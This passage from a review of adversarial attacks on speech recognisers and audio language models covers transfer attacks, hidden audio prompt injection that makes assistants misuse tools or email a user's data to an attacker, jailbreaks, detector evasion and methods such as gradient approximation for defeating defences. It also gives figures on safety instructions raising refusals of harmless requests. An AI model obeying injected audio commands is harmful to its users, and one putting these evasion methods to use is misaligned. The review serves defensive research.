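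These fractions also come from closely related versions of a few attacks, so five out of ten commands is the more informative result. The test was also lenient, because Chen and colleagues counted a success if the command appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcripts, or DeepSpeech's ten, whereas a voice assistant would normally act only on the first. The SNR was about 4 to 12 decibels, so the perturbation had 6% to 41% of the power of the music. In a second test with a different surrogate, Kaldi, they made two commands that worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services.

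Chen and colleagues conclude that transfer is feasible even when the attacker knows nothing about the other model. Their experiment refutes the claim that the difficulty is inherent in speech recognition, but it doesn't show that quiet examples transfer. It also doesn't show that an attacker can choose any command, since half of the commands failed.

### What makes an attack transfer

A simple calculation explains much of the disagreement. Let g be the surrogate's gradient and g′ the gradient of the hidden model. An untargeted attack on the surrogate changes each sample by ε in the direction of the sign of g_i. This raises the hidden model's loss wherever g_i and g′_i have the same sign, and lowers it wherever they differ. If the signs agree on a share a of the samples, and all the g′_i are equally large, then for small changes the loss rises by

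(2a − 1) · ε · Σ |g′_i|

A direct attack on the hidden model would raise its loss by ε · Σ |g′_i|. If the signs of the two models' gradients agree on half of the samples, as they would by chance, the transferred attack achieves nothing. At 55% agreement it achieves a tenth as much as a direct attack, so the perturbation has to be ten times as large, or 20 decibels louder, to have the same effect. At 90% agreement, it has to be only 2 decibels louder.

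The attacker's goal matters at least as much. A targeted attack that aims for "Open the door" needs all 13 characters, including the spaces, to transfer. If each character has a 90% chance of transferring, independently of the others, the attack succeeds only 25% of the time. At 50% per character, it succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, while an untargeted attack would ruin the transcript nearly every time. Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so two of them are much more likely to make the same mistake.

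Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, identified six factors that affect targeted transfer. Two are vocabulary size and sequence length, as the calculation would suggest. The others are input type, output type, the use of recurrent networks (which process speech step by step and carry information forward), and the use of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (a compressed form of the spectrogram common in older systems). DeepSpeech, the model in the 2020 experiment, has a recurrent network and long outputs, so it was an unfavourable choice for an attacker.

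The timing of the hidden words may also affect whether an attack transfers. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSpeech could output "weather" from about 120 milliseconds of sound, faster than anyone can say it. Another recogniser is unlikely to recognise the word in such a short burst. The two-second clips transferred better than other lengths, perhaps because they left about as much time for each word as normal speech does. If so, the perturbations that transfer best are the ones most like real speech, which listeners are also most likely to notice.

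### Newer recognisers

Some changes to recognisers since these experiments help attackers. Some models, such as wav2vec 2.0, first learn from speech without transcripts. This makes recognisers cheap to build, but it may also make several of them easier to attack with the same example. In *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), Olivier and colleagues made targeted examples that transferred between models trained this way, and they call modern recognisers "uniquely vulnerable" for this reason.

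*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with untargeted attacks at an SNR of 20 decibels. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, another self-supervised model, from about 2% to as much as 19%. Perturbations made for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's rate to only 12%. Four variants of the attack left the error rate of the small version of Whisper within about 1.5 percentage points of its 4% rate on clean speech.

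Xie and colleagues point out that HuBERT shares wav2vec 2.0's raw-waveform input and CTC output. Whisper differs in its input, its training on transcribed speech and its decoder, which can use the surrounding words to correct a word distorted by the attack. Because Whisper has all these differences at once, the experiment can't show which one protected it.

Whisper is not immune, however. Jin, Su and colleagues attacked its large version, along with commercial services from Alibaba and iFlytek, using DeepSpeech2 as the surrogate. They reasoned that different recognisers share basic features of sound more than they share the later stages of processing. They therefore took a recording x_t of someone saying a target phrase and added a term that makes the adversarial example resemble it in the early layers of WavLM, a general speech model:

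minimise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + β · [1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(x_t))]

E is the output of the chosen layer, cos measures how closely two sets of features align, and β sets the weight of the new term. The attack is designed to make the surrogate transcribe the phrase, but Jin, Su and colleagues counted it as successful on the other systems if more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. On 200 recordings, the new term raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's service, from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's and from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper. Early layers helped more than later ones, which supports their reasoning.

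The SNR in this test was only 8.8 decibels, and the attacked audio scored 1.7 out of 5 on an automatic measure of speech quality. The perturbations had about 13 times as much power relative to the speech as those of Xie and colleagues. They also covered the whole recording instead of a three-second window, which may explain part of the difference in the results for Whisper.

| Experiment | Surrogate | Tested system | Goal | SNR | Result |
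|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues, 2020 | DeepSpeech | Copies of the same model | Targeted | Not stated | 0 of 17,243 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | DeepSpeech | Microsoft's service | Targeted | 4–12 dB | 5 of 10 commands |
| Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSpeech2 | Alibaba, iFlytek, Whisper | Untargeted | 9 dB | 39–62% |
| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Untargeted | 20 dB | WER up to 19% |
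| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | CTC models | Whisper | Untargeted | 20 dB | Almost no effect |
| Nafez and colleagues, 2026 | Public Whisper | Whisper fine-tuned on Polish | Untargeted | At least 27 dB | WER of 87% |

The quietest perturbations in the table did the most damage because the attacked model was derived from the surrogate. When a company fine-tunes a public model, attackers can therefore use that public model as a much better surrogate than one they could build by querying the company's model.

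### Attacks on live speech

Most of these attacks need the whole recording in advance. A universal perturbation doesn't, because the attacker optimises it over many recordings at once:

maximise over δ: E[ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

The average is over the recordings x with their correct transcripts y. A universal perturbation usually has to be louder, as does one that has to work in many rooms. Jin, Cao and colleagues asked 49 people to rate speech with three earlier universal perturbations, and the average scores were between 1.2 and 1.6 out of 5.

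Xie and colleagues try to do better by guessing what the speaker will say next. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next few words. A small network then uses the audio, the transcript and the prediction to produce a three-second perturbation. The attack needs the recogniser's gradients only during training. In the best case, it raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%, while a universal perturbation raised it to 17.4% and an earlier attack on live speech to 12.2%.

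That best case assumes the system computes instantly, but it takes 0.6 seconds on average. Averaged over the four listening times, the error rate was about 19% with a half-second delay and 17% with a one-second delay. The same network without any text reached 17% and 14%. So the text raised the error rate by about 12 percentage points with no delay, but only by two or three with a realistic one.

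It is also unclear whether the predictions themselves helped. When Xie and colleagues replaced the prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming words, the best error rate was 23.5%, well below the 35.6% with predictions. They conclude that the attack benefits from having text, but that the text doesn't need to match what the speaker says next. This makes it hard to accept their broader claim that prediction quality is now what limits such attacks.

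### Do hiding and transfer conflict?

Abdullah and colleagues found that their loud examples transferred about six times as often as their faint ones, at least for the easiest targets. They explain this by the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible recordings where a model's transcript changes. An attack designed to be inaudible stops just past this boundary. Another model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the same recording may not cross it. A louder perturbation goes further past the first model's boundary, so it is more likely to cross the second model's as well.

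The best evidence on attacks hidden by masking comes from a related task, removing background noise from speech. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four open models built for this task. These models output a waveform, so the attacker's aim was to make the output unintelligible. They kept the perturbation 12 decibels below the calculated masking threshold, accounting for masking just before and after a loud sound as well as during it. With full access to the models, they could make all four produce gibberish, although attacks on one failed more often because its gradients became too large to use.

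Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then tested three of the models. They could transcribe the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising, but almost nothing afterwards. In a separate task, they heard an original clip and an altered one, and had to say which of the two a third clip matched. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant under the cautious test that Schwarzer and colleagues used, but they acknowledge that other tests might find it significant. Some participants did better than others, so the perturbations, though very well hidden, may have been audible to some of them.

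Attacks on denoisers hardly transferred between models. An attack made for one type of denoiser failed on the others. Schwarzer and colleagues also made an attack on two versions of one denoiser, Demucs, and tested it on a third. Even with a relaxed masking limit, the attack caused only minor damage. Hidden universal perturbations were similarly weak, even when every recording had the same background noise and echo. A universal perturbation has to stay below the lowest masking threshold of all the recordings at each moment and frequency, which severely limits how loud it can be.

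A conflict between hiding and transfer would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Isolating it would require making the same attack with and without the masking limit, at the same strength on the surrogate, and comparing how well the two versions transfer between recognisers. Denoisers are also trained to reproduce a waveform, so two of them may have less in common than two recognisers, which have to output the same words.

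There is nevertheless a plausible reason why transferring to other models would conflict with staying inaudible. Every recogniser has to respond to the sounds that distinguish one word from another, so changing those sounds should affect most recognisers, but most listeners would notice. A masked perturbation can use only what people can't hear, and models are less likely to respond to that in the same way. The attack by Nafez and colleagues is not a counterexample, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's response to inaudible sound. The conflict is probably severe for unrelated models and mild for closely related ones.

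### AudioShield and the privacy of speech

A person who wants to keep software from transcribing a call can use an audible perturbation, as long as the other person can still understand what is said. The perturbation also doesn't have to produce a specific wrong transcript. AudioShield, the system in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, takes advantage of both looser requirements.

AudioShield uses VITS, a speech generator, to avoid laying noise over the voice. An encoder turns the speech x into a compact description, the system adds a fixed perturbation δ to this description, and a decoder turns the result back into sound:

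x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

The decoder has learned to produce speech, so the change mostly distorts the voice instead of adding a separate hiss. Jin, Cao and colleagues computed δ on DeepSpeech2, optimising it so that the model output a phrase such as "open the door" for many different recordings. A second term makes δ resemble the description of someone saying that phrase, much like the WavLM term in the other 2025 attack. The same δ works for any speech, so protecting a call needs no further optimisation.

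AudioShield was tested on 2,000 short recordings, and a recording counted as protected if at least half of the characters in its transcript were wrong. With "open the door" as the phrase, AudioShield protected 91% of recordings from Google's service, 78% from Amazon's, 80% from iFlytek's and 81% from Alibaba's. All four services had word error rates below 5% on the original recordings. AudioShield also protected 85% of recordings from Whisper's large version, and 77% and 80% from two recognisers built on language models. In one example, iFlytek's service transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time".

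These are good results for an attack that uses no queries, but the comparison with earlier methods is less fair than it looks. With the phrase "open the door" on iFlytek's service, AudioShield protected 80% of recordings and AdvDDoS, an earlier universal attack, protected 40%. Jin, Cao and colleagues also tried nine other phrases there, and "open the door" was the worst of the ten for AdvDDoS and one of the best for AudioShield. Averaged over all ten, AudioShield protected 71% and AdvDDoS 61%. The researchers also left out recordings for which a service returned nothing, although an empty transcript would protect the speaker too.

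The protection reduces sound quality. An automatic measure gave the protected speech 2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the original recordings, and the 49 listeners gave it 2.91. A larger perturbation protects more recordings but lowers the quality further, to 1.72 at the highest setting tested. The listeners rated only quality. Measuring how many words they understood would be more useful, because people on a call need to follow each other without constantly asking for repetition.

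In a live test with ten recordings, the protection succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts across the four services. Processing added a 409-millisecond delay, which Jin, Cao and colleagues consider acceptable but which would probably make people talk over each other. The protection still worked on 80% of recordings over Zoom, which compresses the sound. Results through a loudspeaker varied more. Siri failed on at least eight of ten recordings at every distance up to half a metre, while Alexa failed on only three to five. These figures are optimistic because only the best of three attempts counted for each recording.

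An eavesdropper who knows about AudioShield could try to undo it. Jin, Cao and colleagues tested several ways of doing so. Smoothing the sound or lowering its sampling rate barely reduced the protection, and passing it through VITS again made the speech unintelligible to people as well as software. They did not test a recogniser trained on AudioShield's own output, which is an obvious countermeasure because the code is public and eavesdroppers can use it to produce as much protected speech with known transcripts as they need.

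A perturbation that protects a private call also has to keep working long after the call ends, whereas an attack on a voice assistant needs to succeed only once. An eavesdropper who stores the recording can try every new recogniser on it for years, or pay someone to listen.

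## Do the same weaknesses appear in audio language models?

Two of the systems that AudioShield disrupted were recognisers built on language models. Besides transcribing speech, audio language models can answer questions about a recording, hold conversations and operate other software. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that an attacker can interfere with all of these tasks, although the strongest results come from attackers who had access to at least part of the model.

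### From sound to action

Luo and colleagues divide an audio language model into an encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns sound into a series of vectors, and the projector converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives them together with any text, such as the developer's instructions, and writes its answer one token at a time. If E is the encoder, A the projector, s the text and r_i the i-th token, the probability of an answer r is

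P(r | x, s) = Π_i P(r_i | A(E(x)), s, r_1 … r_(i−1))

The attacker can change only the recording x, but x affects every factor in the product. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so if an attack makes the model begin its answer with the attacker's words, the rest of the answer tends to continue from them.

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to this design. Some systems transcribe the speech first and give the language model only the text, which a developer can check for suspicious commands. Others convert the sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A system that works with vectors or sound tokens doesn't need a transcript, so the developer may have no text to check.

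A recognition error could already make an older voice assistant open a door. Audio language models add a new difficulty because they have no firm boundary between a recording they should analyse and an instruction they should follow. A command hidden in a meeting recording can put a wrong sentence in a speech recogniser's transcript, but an audio language model summarising the same meeting might carry out the command, using whatever access it has to email or files. Wang, Kang and colleagues add that some assistants store information between sessions, so a false statement from the audio can affect answers in later sessions.

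### Attacking only the encoder

Many companies keep their language model secret but use a public encoder, often Whisper's. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tested whether access to the encoder is enough for an attack. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba with an encoder based on Whisper's. For each of three phrases, they optimised one universal perturbation so that adding it to any recording would make the encoder's output resemble its output for the spoken phrase. They never used the language model's parameters or gradients.

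They added each perturbation to 1,000 recordings from each of three collections that they had not used for optimisation. Averaged over the collections, the model transcribed the audio as the attacker's phrase 72.8% to 92.6% of the time. Random noise with the same amplitude limit never produced any of the phrases. The wake phrase, which activates an assistant, was the hardest to produce and worked on only 61% of one-second clips. Leaving out the language model also made each optimisation step 3.7 times faster and halved the memory required.

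Ziv and colleagues describe this as hijacking the model's behaviour, but they measured success by counting matching transcripts. The experiment shows that an attacker can control what the language model receives, which is serious, but it doesn't show that the model would then carry out a command such as unlocking a door. They also tested only one model. The attack would matter most if the same perturbation worked on several products that share an encoder, but this has not been tested.

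The evidence that people wouldn't notice the perturbation is weak. Ziv and colleagues limited the perturbation to 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible sample value, and compared spectrograms by eye. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,000 on the 16-bit scale, that limit allows an SNR as low as 4 decibels. They didn't run a listening test or play the audio through a loudspeaker.

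### Instructions hidden in a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who alters a recording that someone else later gives to an assistant. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask about the recording, so the team optimised each recording over 100 user requests and tested it with 100 others. They had full access to 13 open models and made separate recordings for each model.

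The attacks aimed at six kinds of misbehaviour, including false information, harmful links and unauthorised use of tools. Average success rates for the six ranged from 79% to 96%. SpeechGPT was much more resistant, and the attacker's text appeared in only 23% to 57% of its answers. It represents sound with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, whereas two of the more vulnerable models have over 16,300. A small vocabulary may erase the fine differences a perturbation depends on. It probably also erases details the model needs to understand speech, so it may not be a practical defence.

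The attack succeeded less often on longer recordings. When Chen, Wang and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the attack on the smallest model succeeded 97% of the time. When they altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording, it succeeded 58% of the time, but altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also sent recordings to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. For two of the agents, they made the recordings using open versions of the same models, and success rates ranged from 52% to 98% depending on the misbehaviour. For the third, they used an open model with the same audio encoder but a different language model, and success rates fell to 14–65%. The lowest rate was for harmful links, in which every character must be correct. All the recordings, 50 for each misbehaviour, had already worked on the open models, so a newly made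 recording would succeed less often.

Chen, Wang and colleagues shaped the perturbation like reverberation to hide it, as in *AdvReverb*. They reported an SNR above 28 decibels, but measured it against a copy of the recording with ordinary reverberation added, so the figure leaves out the echo, which a listener might notice. The study had no human participants, so its claim that the attacks are imperceptible rests on automatic measures. The recordings were delivered as files, which suits an attack on an uploaded video or a meeting recording.

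### Noise played through the air

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) also attacked Qwen2-Audio with full access to the model. They optimised short noises that made the model output a wake phrase or a harmful command. As digital files, the noises worked every time. They then played a four-second noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone.

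Whether the recorded noise worked depended on which distortions Sadasivan and colleagues simulated during optimisation. With no distortions, or with only time shifts and added noise, the success rate was 0%. Time shifts and random gaps in the frequency spectrum raised it to 70%, and including added noise as well raised it to 100%. These percentages come from ten outputs generated with different random seeds, not from ten different noises.

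A second kind of noise, meant to disrupt the transcription of a user's speech, had a weaker effect. In a digital test at the higher volume, it produced a word error rate of 55%, measured against the model's own transcripts of clean speech, compared with 21% for random noise of similar amplitude. At a tenth of that amplitude, the rates were 28% and 21%. The noise also degraded the transcripts more than random noise did when played through the air.

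Sadasivan and colleagues call the noises stealthy, but they only limited the amplitude and didn't ask anyone to listen to them. The limit in the physical tests was 0.1, five times the limit Ziv and colleagues used.

An attacker can also disguise spoken commands instead of optimising a perturbation. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed such commands with a user's speech and tested 11 models without access to their parameters. The disguises included distorted speech, ultrasound and foreign languages. On average, the models followed the attacker's commands 49% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so 69% of the time. Commands in a foreign language, which a multilingual model can follow even though the user may not understand them, succeeded 72% of the time.

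Disguised commands are easier to make than adversarial examples because they need no gradients. Liu, Li and colleagues also tested attacks at distances beyond 2 metres and on a commercial smartphone with human volunteers. Some participants found some of the commands hard to notice or understand. But the attacks often disrupted the user's own request. The models completed 76% of requests without an attack and only 25% with one, so a user might notice something was wrong.

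| Study | Models | Attacker's knowledge | Check on audibility | Played through the air? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziv and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Encoder only | Amplitude limit, spectrograms | No |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 13 open models, 3 commercial agents | Full for the open models | SNR and automatic quality scores | No |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Full | Amplitude limit | Yes, laptop to phone |
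| Liu, Li and colleagues | 11 models, 1 smartphone | None | Human volunteers | Yes, in some tests |

### What protection costs

The safety instruction that Feng and colleagues tested stopped most jailbreaks but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. It reduced the average success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but those averages include harmful requests spoken with no attempt at a jailbreak. If those requests are excluded, the rate fell from 28.0% to 7.7%.

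Refusals increased even though the instruction explicitly told the models to answer harmless questions on sensitive topics. Many of the harmless test requests were borderline, such as a request for a story about a character who uses heroin. The models would probably refuse far fewer everyday questions, such as ones about the weather.

Even so, the instruction can cause many unnecessary refusals because most users aren't attackers. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. At the measured rates, the instruction stops about 18 more attacks and refuses about 2,900 more harmless requests. The number of extra refusals would be lower with everyday requests, but an assistant that rarely faces attacks could still annoy many users for each attack it stops.

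The increase in refusals also varied greatly between models. For MiDashengLM, the instruction cut attack success from 32.0% to 10.7% and raised refusals only from 5% to 14%. For Mistral's Voxtral Small, the instruction raised refusals from 1% to 51%, and attacks still succeeded 17.2% of the time. One type of attack, which hides the harmful request among harmless ones, succeeded more often on Voxtral Small with the instruction (50%) than without it (39%). Developers therefore need to test an instruction on the model they plan to use it with.

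There is also little reason to expect such instructions to stop optimised perturbations. Feng and colleagues tested jailbreaks that reword a request, vary the voice or process the audio in ordinary ways, so the model can still recognise the request as harmful. When Sadasivan and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, their wake-phrase attack still worked every time. When Chen, Wang and colleagues warned a model with examples of hidden instructions, the attack success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour.

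Defences that examine the audio or the model's internal calculations did better, but attackers may be able to adapt to them. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, compressing the recorded noise with a neural network stopped the attack completely, though they warn that an attacker could prepare for this. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on how much attention the model paid to the recording and to the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% after they reduced the attack's effect on attention to avoid detection.

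Liu, Li and colleagues built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks the request if a second speaker seems to give a command. It reduced the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. Out of 200 harmless requests in each setting, it blocked none with the background noise of a public station, 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, which is one of the places where people would most want an assistant that listens to several speakers.

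### Why the success rate is not enough

A model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses many requests, including harmless ones. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, for example, attacks on MOSS-Audio-4B succeeded only 5.3% of the time, but the model refused 56% of harmless requests even without a defence.

An attack's success rate can also be low because the model often fails to follow instructions of any kind. In the tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the attacker least often, at 27%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

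The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The most successful jailbreak in the comparison by Feng and colleagues used 20 versions of each request in different voices and languages, and counted as successful if any of them worked. Its success rate was 45.8%, about what 20 independent attempts would give if each had a 3% chance of working. Presenting the request as role-play succeeded 37.6% of the time with a single attempt and took 12 seconds instead of 75. The role-play attack is probably the greater practical threat, although its success rate is lower.

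Finally, the attack's success rate depends on what counts as success. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to make Voxtral Mini read a user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. The attacker's text appeared in 89% of the model's answers, but the model completed both actions only 59% of the time. When it did not, it was often because it had asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, a safeguard that a measure based on text alone would have missed.

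### Which requests have researchers met?

Wen and colleagues asked for attacks that work on different kinds of model and need fewer queries. Chen, Wang and colleagues' method works on different kinds of model, but a single recording transferred only to closely related models, and they acknowledge that transfer between model families is still poor. Their attack and the encoder attack need no queries to the final target, but both require access to a suitable public model or encoder.

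Researchers have begun to run the requested physical tests. Sadasivan and colleagues used one laptop and one phone in one room, and didn't report the distance between the devices. Liu, Li and colleagues varied distance and angle, but used disguised speech instead of optimised perturbations. Feng and colleagues used synthetic speech supplied as audio files, so their figures for the drawbacks of protection may not hold for spontaneous speech in a noisy home.

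Measurement of delay and refusals of harmless requests has improved most, largely because Feng and colleagues measured both, as they had asked others to do. They left measuring how suspicious the attacks sounded to future work. None of the three studies of optimised perturbations used listeners, and none used a model of hearing, which Abdullah and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Chen, Wang and colleagues rejected masking because earlier research had found that simple filters can remove perturbations hidden this way.

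Luo and colleagues wanted automated attackers that adapt to the model, and they wanted to count the conversational turns before it fails. An attack that tries 20 random versions of a request is automated, but it doesn't adapt after failures, and each attempt is a single turn. None of these studies has combined the hardest conditions, which are an optimised perturbation that listeners fail to notice, playback across a room, and a commercial assistant whose model the attacker cannot inspect.

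## What must a test of a defence include?

The detector that Chen, Wang and colleagues built missed far more attacks once they changed the attack to avoid it. The result against the changed attack is the better guide to how well the detector would work against a determined attacker. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence in full and uses that knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) made adaptive attacks the standard test of a defence. Both papers deal mainly with images, but the same methods work on sound.

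### Why stopping old attacks proves little

Researchers tuned existing attacks to the models and defences of their time, so an old attack may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adjusted it. A defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each recording, provided that it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from the system's answers.

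A recent speech defence shows how much this assumption matters. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, run a recogniser at three levels of numerical precision and flag a recording if the transcripts disagree. They measure detection by the chance that an attack looks more suspicious than a clean recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against ordinary attacks on three German models, the detector scored 0.86 to 0.94. They then optimised the attack for all three precisions at once:

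minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ + c · (1/3) · Σ_p ℓ(f_p(x + δ), t)

Here f_p is the recogniser running at precision p. The detector's score fell to between 0.47 and 0.48, and every attack still produced the target transcript. Avoiding the detector lowered the segmental SNR by only 1 to 2.4 decibels. Tramèr and colleagues had broken a similar image defence six years earlier by averaging the outputs of models with different precision.

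### Gradient masking

Gradient masking stops gradient attacks without making the model any harder to fool. A simple example is a defence that rounds every audio sample to the nearest multiple of 256. A sample of 1,100 becomes 1,024. Raising it by 1 makes no difference after rounding, so its gradient is zero and projected gradient descent doesn't change it. But raising it by 60 gives 1,160, which rounds to 1,280, so the recogniser receives a change of 256, and changes like this can still fool it even though the attack can't find them.

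Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of useless gradients. Operations such as rounding can destroy the gradient, randomness can change it from one run to the next, and a long chain of computations can make it vanish or explode.

An attacker can get past a step that blocks gradients by using a differentiable stand-in. Let g be the defence and f the recogniser. Many defences change the audio only slightly, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can calculate the gradient as if g did nothing:

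∇_x ℓ(f(g(x)), t) ≈ ∇_z ℓ(f(z), t), evaluated at z = g(x)

Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Run the altered recording through the real defence and the recogniser, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the recogniser to get a gradient for every sample of the processed audio.
3. Apply that gradient directly to the perturbation, skipping the defence.

In the rounding example, the attack now keeps pushing the sample upwards until it passes 1,152 and rounds to the next multiple. If a defence changes the audio too much for this shortcut, the attacker can use a smooth function that approximates it. The gradients are slightly wrong either way, so the attack usually needs more steps. Running the real defence in step 1 is also important. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in there too, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against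 another.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that the defenders had set. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell to zero when the new attack used a differentiable approximation of this conversion. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, the new attack reduced accuracy from the reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieved about 50%, so adding the defence had made the model less robust.

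The original test of that defence contained a clue. Examples made on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can always use the transferred examples too, so a white-box attack that does worse must be flawed. Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- An attack with one step beats an attack with many.
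- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing a larger perturbation doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

The last sign is suspicious because an attacker with no limit could replace the recording with someone saying the target phrase. These signs can show that a test is flawed, but a test without them may still be flawed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some cases of gradient masking do not fit them.

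### Random defences and repeated tries

A defence may also process each recording at random, for instance by adding noise. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages over several:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σ_j ∇ℓ(f(r_j(x + δ)), t)

Here r_j is the j-th draw of the random processing. Attackers use the same method, expectation over transformation, to deal with unknown rooms. By averaging over ten draws per step, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to zero on an image classifier that randomly switches off parts of its network. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers thought that an attack over many random choices would be computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried left accuracy at 32.8%. Averaging the gradients reduced it to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong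 on all ten tries.

The attack has to average the gradients at every step. For another defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the designers had averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that didn't work well, and reported about 57% accuracy. Averaging the gradients instead lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% reported for the same model without the defence.

Randomness also gives the attacker more chances. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If the defence holds with probability p independently on each try, it holds N times in a row with probability p^N. An attack that succeeds on 5% of tries therefore succeeds at least once in 50 tries with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Fourteen tries give it a better than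 even chance. To keep the risk over 50 tries down to 5%, the defence would have to stop all but about one try in a thousand.

Ordinary tests are too small to show that an attack's success rate is very low. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would have a nearly 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

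The average success rate isn't enough either. A rate of 5% could mean that every adversarial recording works on one try in twenty, or that one recording in twenty always works and the rest never do. After 50 tries each, 92% of the recordings would have worked at least once in the first case, but still only 5% in the second. Evaluators should therefore play each recording many times and report the results for each one.

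Lucas and colleagues recommend using the same random numbers every time, so that an input that fails once always fails. This works for a digital file but would probably help less for audio played through the air, because noise and small movements change what the microphone picks up at each playback. An attacker can also prepare 50 different recordings instead of repeating one.

### When the adaptive attack is too weak

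By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences with some form of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas and found stronger attacks against all of them, even though most had passed such a test.

One was a detector of attacks on speech recognition. A recogniser should transcribe the first half of a normal recording much the same whether or not it receives the rest, but a perturbation optimised for the whole recording may not work on half of it. The detector compares the two transcripts and rejects the recording if they differ too much. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, but these sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which is one of the warning signs.

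Tramèr and colleagues used an attack much like one of those three. With x_pre as the first part of the recording and t_pre as the matching part of the target, they minimised

ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + ℓ(f(x_pre + δ_pre), t_pre)

They always took t_pre from the attacker's target. Taking it from the recogniser's current output, which may still be wrong, could have made the two terms conflict. Since one version of the detector cuts the recording at a random point, they optimised for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters at once. The attack produced the target and fooled the detector every time. The median size of the perturbation's largest sample rose from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, an increase of 1 decibel.

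Sometimes an adaptive attack fails only because it stops too soon. One defence combined several image classifiers, and its designers reported 48% accuracy after ten attack steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different kind reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. Athalye and colleagues add that evaluators should run several attacks on each input and count a success if any of them works, since two attacks that each succeed on half of the recordings might together succeed on all of them.

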